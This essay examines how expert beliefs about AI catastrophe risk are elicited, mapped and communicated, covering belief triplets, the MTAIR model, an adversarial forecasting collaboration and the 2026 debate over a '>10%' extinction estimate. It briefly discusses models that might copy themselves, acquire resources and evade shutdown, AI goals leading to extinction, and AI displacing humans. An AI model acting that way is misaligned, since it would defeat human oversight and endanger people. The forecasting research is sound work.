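An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and has substantial evidence against catastrophe. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. If a survey recorded only "25 per cent", they would appear to agree. The distinction would be useful for an answer like Irving's 50 per cent, which partly reflects unsettled arguments. Policymakers could start using it by asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

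However, the match between the two triplets depends on Lohn's rule. If an analyst instead split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the first triplet would still give 0.25, but the second would give 0.499, and the die would give 5/12 instead of 1/3. The analyst has to choose an assumption about the unseen faces because neither calculation can determine what is on them.

Combining triplets requires more choices. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident of catastrophe, and shows how the result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85 and 80 per cent. When the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule removes the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts that part as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean of the odds, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

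| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| It is all evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| It is all evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| It is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| It is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

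The same two answers can therefore produce a belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. Asking the experts for full triplets would remove the guesswork about the remainder, but the analyst would still have to decide how reliable the experts are, whether their evidence is independent and what to do when they contradict each other. Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange results and that none is always best. He also acknowledges that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had less practice with them than with probabilities. His main aim is to communicate risk more clearly, whether or not the numbers are more accurate.

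Triplets are also harder to check against events. Forecasters who repeatedly give 25 per cent to things that never happen will eventually look badly calibrated. But an answer that assigns 0.996 to ignorance is compatible with almost any outcome, so someone could give such answers to avoid ever being wrong. An organiser should ask people who report a lot of ignorance what information they lack, and how their answer would change if they had it.

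## Mapping where researchers disagree

A probability leaves out the reasoning behind it, even when it comes with a separate figure for ignorance. A map of beliefs records which claims a person accepts, how those claims depend on one another, and which ones most affect the conclusion. A poll can show that two researchers put the risk from AI at 20 and 0.4 per cent, but only a map can show whether they disagree about every claim or just one.

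Correlations between survey answers, such as those behind Field's two sets of beliefs, are not enough for this, because they don't show which opinion a person would give up if another turned out to be false.

### Concepts, causes and quantities

A conceptual dispute is about what a word means, or whether the idea behind it makes sense. Two researchers can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it "has goals". Manheim warns that asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is unhelpful if respondents understand the term differently or reject it altogether. More data won't settle such a dispute, but a better definition might.

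People can also agree on what the words mean but disagree about what causes what. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people how their estimate of AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower, and four said the same. Even a perfect forecast of economic growth would not resolve their disagreement, because some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous systems were on the way.

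Disputes about quantities are the most familiar kind. For example, one person gives even odds of superintelligent AI by 2030, and another is 90 per cent confident that it won't exist before 2050. If they mean the same thing by "superintelligent", evidence about the pace of progress should gradually bring their forecasts closer.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts premises into similar categories: definitional, factual, causal and moral. The moral premises are easy to miss when disagreements are mapped only by probability. One sceptic in Rosenberg's study thought a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. Someone else could accept the 1 per cent estimate and consider that risk tolerable.

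### One disputed step

Suppose Ana and Ben each divide the risk of extinction into three steps and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The figures are invented.

| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to overpower humanity by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Some of these systems have aims that conflict with human survival | 50% | 1% |
| People fail to stop them, and everyone dies | 50% | 50% |
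| **Risk of extinction by this route** | **20%** | **0.4%** |

Ana's result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.004. Her estimate is 50 times his, although they agree on two of the three steps. If Ben adopted Ana's figure for the systems' aims, his estimate would also be 20 per cent. Debating how soon AI will become powerful would not narrow the gap, because they already agree on that step.

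The ratio between two final estimates is the product of the ratios at each step. If two people agree on two of three steps and differ by a factor of 50 on the other, their final estimates also differ by a factor of 50. Moderate differences at several steps can produce a similarly large gap. Somebody who gives about 58 per cent at each of three steps ends up at 20 per cent, while somebody who gives about 10.6 per cent at each ends up at 0.12 per cent. These two people have no single crux, but a poll of final estimates could not distinguish them from a pair whose whole disagreement was about one step.

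Researchers who give the same figure for a late step may also agree less than they seem to. To answer the last question, Ben has to imagine hostile AI systems that he thinks will almost certainly never exist. If he imagines weaker systems than Ana does, they have given the same figure for different events.

### How MTAIR draws the map

The MTAIR team built a much larger diagram of this kind in the modelling program Analytica. Its nodes represent hypotheses and cruxes, its edges show how these relate, and its outputs are the likelihoods of various failure scenarios.

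When experts agree on how a system works, a modeller can ask them to check a diagram of it and then give a probability distribution for each node. A program draws a random value for every node, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Experts on AI risk disagree about the diagram itself. Some expect AI to be aligned by default, others think at least some possible systems would be misaligned, and others think almost none would be aligned. The MTAIR team therefore wanted to represent these rival assumptions in the model instead of choosing one and averaging everyone's numbers.

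An expert's answer can also reveal a missing edge. An expert who is asked how quickly computer hardware will improve might say that it depends on economic growth, which early AI systems could speed up. The modeller can then add an edge between AI progress and hardware progress, and has two estimates of hardware progress instead of one.

The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", its term for reasons to doubt the model as a whole. These include the unreliability of long-term forecasts, of elicitation in general and of the team's own elicitation. Others are mistakes in the diagram, badly chosen reference classes, cognitive biases and possibilities that nobody has thought of.

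Anyone who doubts a model needs another estimate to fall back on. Suppose a model's risk estimate is 20 per cent, and a policymaker gives the model a 40 per cent chance of being sound. If the policymaker would otherwise believe 2 per cent, the combined estimate is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2, or 9.2 per cent. If the policymaker would otherwise believe 30 per cent, it is 26 per cent, so distrusting the model raises the estimate. Recording meta-uncertainties is honest, but someone still has to supply the fallback estimate from outside the diagram.

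### Sorting cards

Before asking for any numbers, Manheim and his colleagues wanted to know whether experts understood the same terms in the same way. They adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The interviewer gives the participant a set of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety.
2. The participant groups the cards in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms, and talks through the reasons and any doubts.
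3. The participant adds cards for missing ideas and duplicates any card that belongs in more than one group.
4. The interviewer asks what a term means, why certain cards are together, how the groups are related, and whether other people would agree.
5. The interviewer keeps the final arrangement and notes on the conversation, and compares them with those from other participants.

Card sorting can reveal conceptual disputes that a questionnaire would hide. One researcher might put "deception" beside "fraud", as something people do with AI, while another puts it beside "mesa-optimizer", as something a model might learn to do. If a survey asked both how likely "AI deception" was, they would be answering different questions. If a participant cannot place a card, the organiser also learns not to ask for a probability about that concept.

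The team admitted that it had not found a clear way to summarise or present the results, except through long qualitative discussion. The usual approach is to count how often people put each pair of cards together. With 30 cards there are 435 pairs, which is manageable, but participants create cards that nobody else has, put one card in several groups, and place the same two cards together for opposite reasons. This makes the sessions informative, but it also makes the counts harder to interpret.

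When Manheim described the method, the team had tested it only internally, and the model was available only privately. The project published a summary report on the model in 2022, but it does not appear to have published any card sorts with outside experts. MTAIR is therefore more useful as a design for mapping disagreements than as evidence of what AI researchers believe.

### An adversarial collaboration

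Rosenberg's study went further by having people who disagreed work out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after the XPT's participants had failed to converge. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved many of them. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project over eight weeks, with a median of 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned. They debated online, and moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between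 members of the two groups.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
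| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups moved slightly closer, though not necessarily because they persuaded each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

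Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Sceptics knew their opponents thought alignment was technically hard and competition would make companies careless. The concerned group knew sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult. This is only a modest test, since people can list an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

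### How much one crux could explain

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick, ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it happened, P(U | C). The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen:

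P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The crux that narrowed the disagreement between the most pairs of opponents was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, the pair whose disagreement it reduced by the median amount.

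| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of METR reaching this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if METR reaches it | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Their estimates are 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to about 30.3 points if METR found these abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it did not. To work out the expected gap, the researchers combined the two people's chances of the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17 per cent:

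0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

On this arithmetic, the crux would narrow the gap by about 1 point, or between 4 and 5 per cent. The report's own figures are 1.22 points and 5.35 per cent, probably because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, then converted the result into points. Elsewhere, the report says a single crux could explain 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. That range seems to come from a different measure, which is how much participants would learn from their own most informative question, as a share of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. This measure does not describe the gap between two people.

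Even the narrowing of 1 point depends on how the researchers pooled the chances of the discovery. By her own figures, Yael should expect her estimate to stay the same on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake considers the discovery less likely than she does.

Most of the expected agreement between the two groups also comes from the discovery not happening. In that case, the median concerned participant would go from 25 to about 22.8 per cent. If the discovery did happen, the median sceptic would go up tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1 per cent chance of happening.

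A small result was likely from the start. To be consistent, a person's current estimate of a risk must equal the average of their possible future estimates, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising the estimate to 1 per cent. The organisers also asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either group.

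*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, gives another reason. It notes that when theories differ as widely as they may in a pre-paradigmatic field, looking for a test on which all of them make predictions can lead to one that is peripheral to what the theories are about. Events before 2030 may be peripheral to AI risk in this way, because sceptics mostly expect any danger much later, and some concerned participants expect it from systems unlike those that anyone could test by then.

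### Cruxes that push people apart

Some information would probably widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6 per cent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to say this, so the most likely result is that they don't, the concerned participants become slightly more worried, and the sceptics' estimates stay the same.

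The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, they would assume something important had happened, not that they would simply copy their peers. But the two groups trust different people, so their answers depend on who they think the experts are.

Several popular topics mattered little. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk if the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. The concerned gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 20 per cent, but neither group expected the outcome to change their estimates much. AI has since solved famous open problems, which should have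 done little to settle the dispute if the participants' answers were accurate.

Their answers may not have been accurate. The concerned participants predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of political attention to AI. In ten-minute forecasts, their median estimate of the risk rose to 37 per cent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they spent an hour on the same question, it fell to 17 per cent. Perhaps the extra time led them to consider the public reaction. Organisers who use conditional forecasts should at least ask for them twice.

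### What remained

Rosenberg and colleagues think four differences account for much of the remaining gap: how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned participants. But the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

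The groups disagreed less about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

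The figures are separate medians, so the sceptics' first three do not add up to 30. They suggest that part of the dispute is about timing. But the list also includes outcomes that people would survive, and the groups remain far apart on extinction itself. The median estimate for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 was 12 per cent among the concerned and 0.02 per cent among the sceptics.

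Some conceptual disputes also remained. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study shared many of the concerned group's views but found the focus on extinction misleading, because they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. The same reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that really represented their interests. The survey's question doesn't settle this, and some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad.

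### Locating the dispute in other studies

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a pilot study that closely resembles the example of Ana and Ben. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, and whether such an acceleration would disrupt society. The experts gave the acceleration a median chance of 20 per cent and the superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters 18 per cent, so that assumption removed most of their disagreement about whether the acceleration would happen.

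The two groups disagreed much more on the second step, where the questions covered disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster. The exact figures are not robust, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The pattern is still informative, because more tests of AI's research ability would address the first step, on which the groups already nearly agree.

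Researchers who share a high estimate of the risk can also worry about different things. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) includes a survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett of which scenarios for existential catastrophe AI safety and governance researchers found most likely, rather than how large the overall risk was. Of the 135 researchers invited, 75 (56 per cent) responded. They disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own estimates. The invitations went mainly to leading safety and governance organisations, so the survey can map disagreements within that community but not with its critics.

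Interviews can show where people's reasons diverge. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Such systems might design better successors, which would then do the same. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 described a similar path from coding assistants to systems that carry out research on their own.

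Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A map of the disagreement could centre on that distinction, because both optimists and sceptics recognised it.

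Company researchers said they had seen objections to AI progress fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anybody who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. But opinions did not divide perfectly by employer. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion.

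These interviews are more reliable as a list of reasons than as a measure of how many researchers hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to classify many of the answers. They report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. In the body of the paper, they report that half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this, and that six others said it would depend on the circumstances.

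LEAP can attach numbers to one branch of the map. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

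| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert might give exactly the figures in the bottom row and think one of the two scenarios must occur. If this expert sees a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, their estimate of the overall risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 per cent. If they see a 60 per cent chance, it is 6.8 per cent. Their estimate stays between 2 and 10 per cent whatever they believe about the speed of progress, so anyone whose estimate is 0.1 or 40 per cent must disagree with them about something besides the speed of progress.

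The written answers suggest that optimists and pessimists agree that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagree about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. A survey could ask directly what governments would do after an AI accident that killed a thousand people.

### Do maps improve discussion?

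The commenter on Manheim's post thought that a map of researchers' beliefs would lead to a better discussion. Rosenberg's study is evidence that such a discussion wouldn't bring people to agree, since eight weeks of supported debate produced very little convergence. The evidence that it could help them learn what they disagree about is more encouraging. The study's participants described each other's arguments well, and METR's pilot found one disagreement that a test of AI could largely settle and another that it probably couldn't.

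Adversarial collaborations elsewhere also seem to have produced modest gains. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The paper reports that scholars rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view. The respondents had been willing to work with an opponent and were judging their own open-mindedness, so the results may overstate the method's benefits.

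None of these studies compared people who used a map with similar people who only talked. An organiser could randomly assign pairs of opponents to discuss AI risk with or without a map, then ask each person privately which step of the argument they disagreed on. If pairs with a map named the same step more often, the map would have helped them understand their dispute, even if nobody's estimate changed.

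### Whose map it is

A critic can object that the categories used to map disagreement favour one school. A safety researcher writing the first set of cards will choose different terms from someone who thinks the main danger is corporate power. The adversarial collaboration was also somewhat asymmetrical. The organisers gave the sceptics a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and arranged question sessions for them with experts on AI risk. The concerned participants were given no equivalent sceptical reading.

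The structure of the diagram can favour a conclusion. One concerned participant pointed out that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires three events, each with a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the risk is 12.5 per cent. If survival requires three events, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, and the risk is about 66 per cent. Many people who saw only one of the lists would find its figures reasonable.

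Defenders of mapping can reply that every discussion has a structure and that a diagram at least makes it visible. Participants can add cards, reject a node or draw a rival diagram, which a survey with fixed questions doesn't allow. This reply is good if the organiser makes use of those options. The organiser could start some sessions with blank cards, have a critic draft half of the nodes, and ask everyone to describe both a route to extinction and a route to survival. When the two answers conflict, the participant can decide which steps to revise. The organiser still has to choose who takes part, and a diagram can't correct for leaving out a school of thought.

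The other objection is that a map can make weak claims look stronger than they are. Speculation about the motives of superintelligent systems gets the same kind of box as a measured trend in computing power. Once each box contains a probability, the program can calculate a result to any number of decimal places, and readers may mistake the care that went into the diagram for evidence for its claims.

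A mapmaker can reply that weak claims already influence people when they are buried in an essay, and are easier to attack when each has its own box. Ben can point to the one step he rejects without answering Ana's whole argument. But this only helps readers who examine the steps, and many will see only the final percentage. To make that less likely, the mapmaker can label each node as a measurement, an experimental result, an argument or a guess, and leave out the combined probability when it depends mainly on guesses.

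## Using the results in public debate and policy

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger offered no model or survey to support the figure. His post had 40 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

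News headlines changed the estimate. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left out "more than", although the summary kept Hubinger's remark that current risks are low. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the estimate to the wrong man and moved the deadline to 2030, but the article reported both correctly. The deadline matters because, if the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Someone who expects the danger to grow as AI improves would put the figure for 2030 even lower.

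Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's estimate alongside those of other well-known people. Hinton's was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The article also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was about to hold a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

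### What the critics objected to

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that a stated probability of extinction from AI is a hunch expressed as a percentage. Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, but nobody has measured or calculated anything comparable for extinction by AI. She concludes that the public has to trust the speaker's reputation instead of a method, and that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as the deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million.

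*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that stating a probability implies that the speaker has both expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists who gave figures for Covid-19 had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms to reason from. Gold accepts AI researchers warning people and explaining what could go wrong, as long as they don't give a probability. His additional point that Hubinger graduated only in 2019 is weaker, because Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, has no record of superintelligent systems to study either.

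Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, objects to the abuse of trust. He argues that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public can't check every technical claim and has to rely on them. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) notes that Coxon mentions attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons without being an expert on either. He also argues from his own field that engineering takes physical work as well as intelligence, and that robots seem unlikely to be able to do this work on the timescale of the extinction fears. His claim about robots is also a forecast that outsiders can't easily check.

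Even these critics altered the figure. Shendruk restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", and Cantrill attributes the 10 per cent to Coxon as well.

An honest statement can still mislead, as Valentine (2026) explains in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. Valentine points out that most probabilities people come across, such as the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure, so listeners assume that an expert's figure does too. A client would be angry if a financial adviser said that a portfolio had a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing, even if the guess was sincere.

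The critics are right that no accepted theory or relevant track record supports Hubinger's number, but it is less clear that he should have kept it to himself.

### Why state a number at all?

Scott Alexander had answered much of this before Hubinger's post. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he argues that people can give a probability without claiming to know a lot. A person can reasonably say 50 per cent for a fair coin and also for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask. Words are less clear than numbers, because "unlikely" could mean 5 or 25 per cent, and people might act differently on each. Morgan's exercise with the EPA's advisers supports this point, since they disagreed enormously about the meaning of "likely".

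Alexander's reply works well among people who share the convention. Most of the millions who saw Hubinger's post probably didn't, and they had no practical way to ask him what he meant.

Stating a belief as a number also makes it easier to challenge. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) objected that this made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, going by the betting odds. Pinker could not have made that comparison if Alexander had said only that extinction was "a real possibility".

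Numbers can also reveal contradictions between forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of various sizes. They give less than a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050. Human extinction by 2036 would kill far more people than that, so nobody can consistently accept both their figure and Hubinger's. But if humanity survives to 2036, that will hardly show who was right, since Hubinger's estimate gave survival a chance of almost 90 per cent.

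Holding back concerns can also mislead people. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their words in the press and express more fear in private. If so, officials who relied on public statements underestimated how worried the industry was. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said the more senior employees were generally more concerned.

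Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of such testimony. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that critics hear hypocrisy or marketing when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI. Coxon says he left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely in his case, but not for colleagues who stayed.

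People can speak publicly about AI risk without giving a number, as Gold recommends. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. His readers learned that he was worried, though not whether he was more worried than Hubinger. Valentine finds a drawback in every alternative. A long explanation is rarely quoted in full, vague words don't convey the estimate, and a survey's median isn't the speaker's own view. As a compromise, insiders could give their own figure together with the range from a survey, so that readers can see that other researchers disagree.

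### Four uses of elicited beliefs

How much support a stated belief needs depends on how people use it. They may use it to refute a claim about what researchers think, show the range of opinion, choose what to investigate, or set a policy threshold.

A single sincere counterexample, such as Hubinger's post, disproves the claim that nobody inside AI companies fears extinction. But Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, and showing that a fear is common requires a fair sample. Zeteo collected warnings from nine people, including some who had left their companies. It could have found nine volunteers whether most of the industry agreed with them or few did. The ESPAI provides a reasonable sample of authors at technical venues, despite its non-response, but none of the surveys discussed so far provides one of company staff. An outside body could fill that gap with an anonymous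 survey of every employee.

To show the range of opinion, organisers have to include all the main camps, ask them the same question and publish the spread of answers. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, gives a good example from foreign policy. Asked about 2035, 46 per cent of the experts expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Few chose anything in between, so an average would have described a future hardly anybody expected. Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects progress to keep requiring expensive computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs to make it cheap.

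The ESPAI and the XPT give a range of estimates for the groups they sampled. Shendruk notes that answers in nearly every XPT group ran from 0 to about 75 per cent, and takes this as a sign that the figures are made up. The spread is a reason not to rely on any single estimate, but for a journalist describing the debate, it is the main finding. Lists of famous people's estimates are a poor substitute, because people are included because they are famous and were often answering different questions.

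An opinion can also be a good reason to investigate a claim without being a good reason to believe it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he began to study the arguments because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. Studying them was sensible even if none of those people can forecast extinction.

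Deciding which research to fund requires more than estimates of P(doom). Gowers calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but no survey of P(doom) shows whether mathematicians could achieve such a cut. Survey organisers also need to collect participants' reasons and find out which evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg's study and METR's pilot provide some of this information, but from few participants.

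Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about which machines would provide it. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped them foresee laptops and games consoles. An accurate P(doom) could be just as unhelpful to someone choosing between research on biological defences and research on how models acquire goals.

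Estimates have to meet the highest standard when they are used to set a policy threshold. A regulator needs a fairly accurate probability for a defined event, and an idea of how much a rule would reduce that probability and at what cost. Current studies don't provide this for extinction, and they provide only rough guesses for lesser catastrophes. The MIT team has nevertheless compared its panel's figures with a threshold.

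### From 10 per cent to "intolerable"

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, argues that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. The summary doesn't name any of these frameworks, but it compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

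The inference looks safe only if the panel's figure is treated as the same kind of estimate as a reactor's accident risk, which it is not. On that reading, a 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, and no regulator would license a reactor with a 2 per cent chance each year of killing a million people.

Regulators in these industries set limits for particular harms, such as the loss of an aircraft. The catastrophes the panel assessed included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage and the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. Governments already tolerate a high chance of some losses on this scale. A recession that cut American output by 1 per cent would cost around $300 billion, and recessions happen far more often than once in fifty years. The panel's 10 per cent figure doesn't separate financial losses from deaths. If most of it refers to financial losses, insurance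 and better security might be an adequate response, but if it refers to deaths, the case for strict limits is much stronger.

The limits also assume an estimate like an aircraft engineer's, which is based on tests, flight records and the failure rates of parts, and which a regulator can check step by step. The panel's figure is the average opinion of people who disagreed sharply. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. If panellists used it that way, any poorly understood risk would cross the line. Of the 24 risks, 18 did cross it. Perhaps all of these risks are that large, but such a threshold would give a regulator little help in deciding where to start.

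Engineers in other industries also rely on judgement, since Rae and Alexander found that targets for safety-critical systems are often too strict for anyone to demonstrate that they have been met. But these engineers understand the parts of the machines they are judging, and they have long records of faults and near misses.

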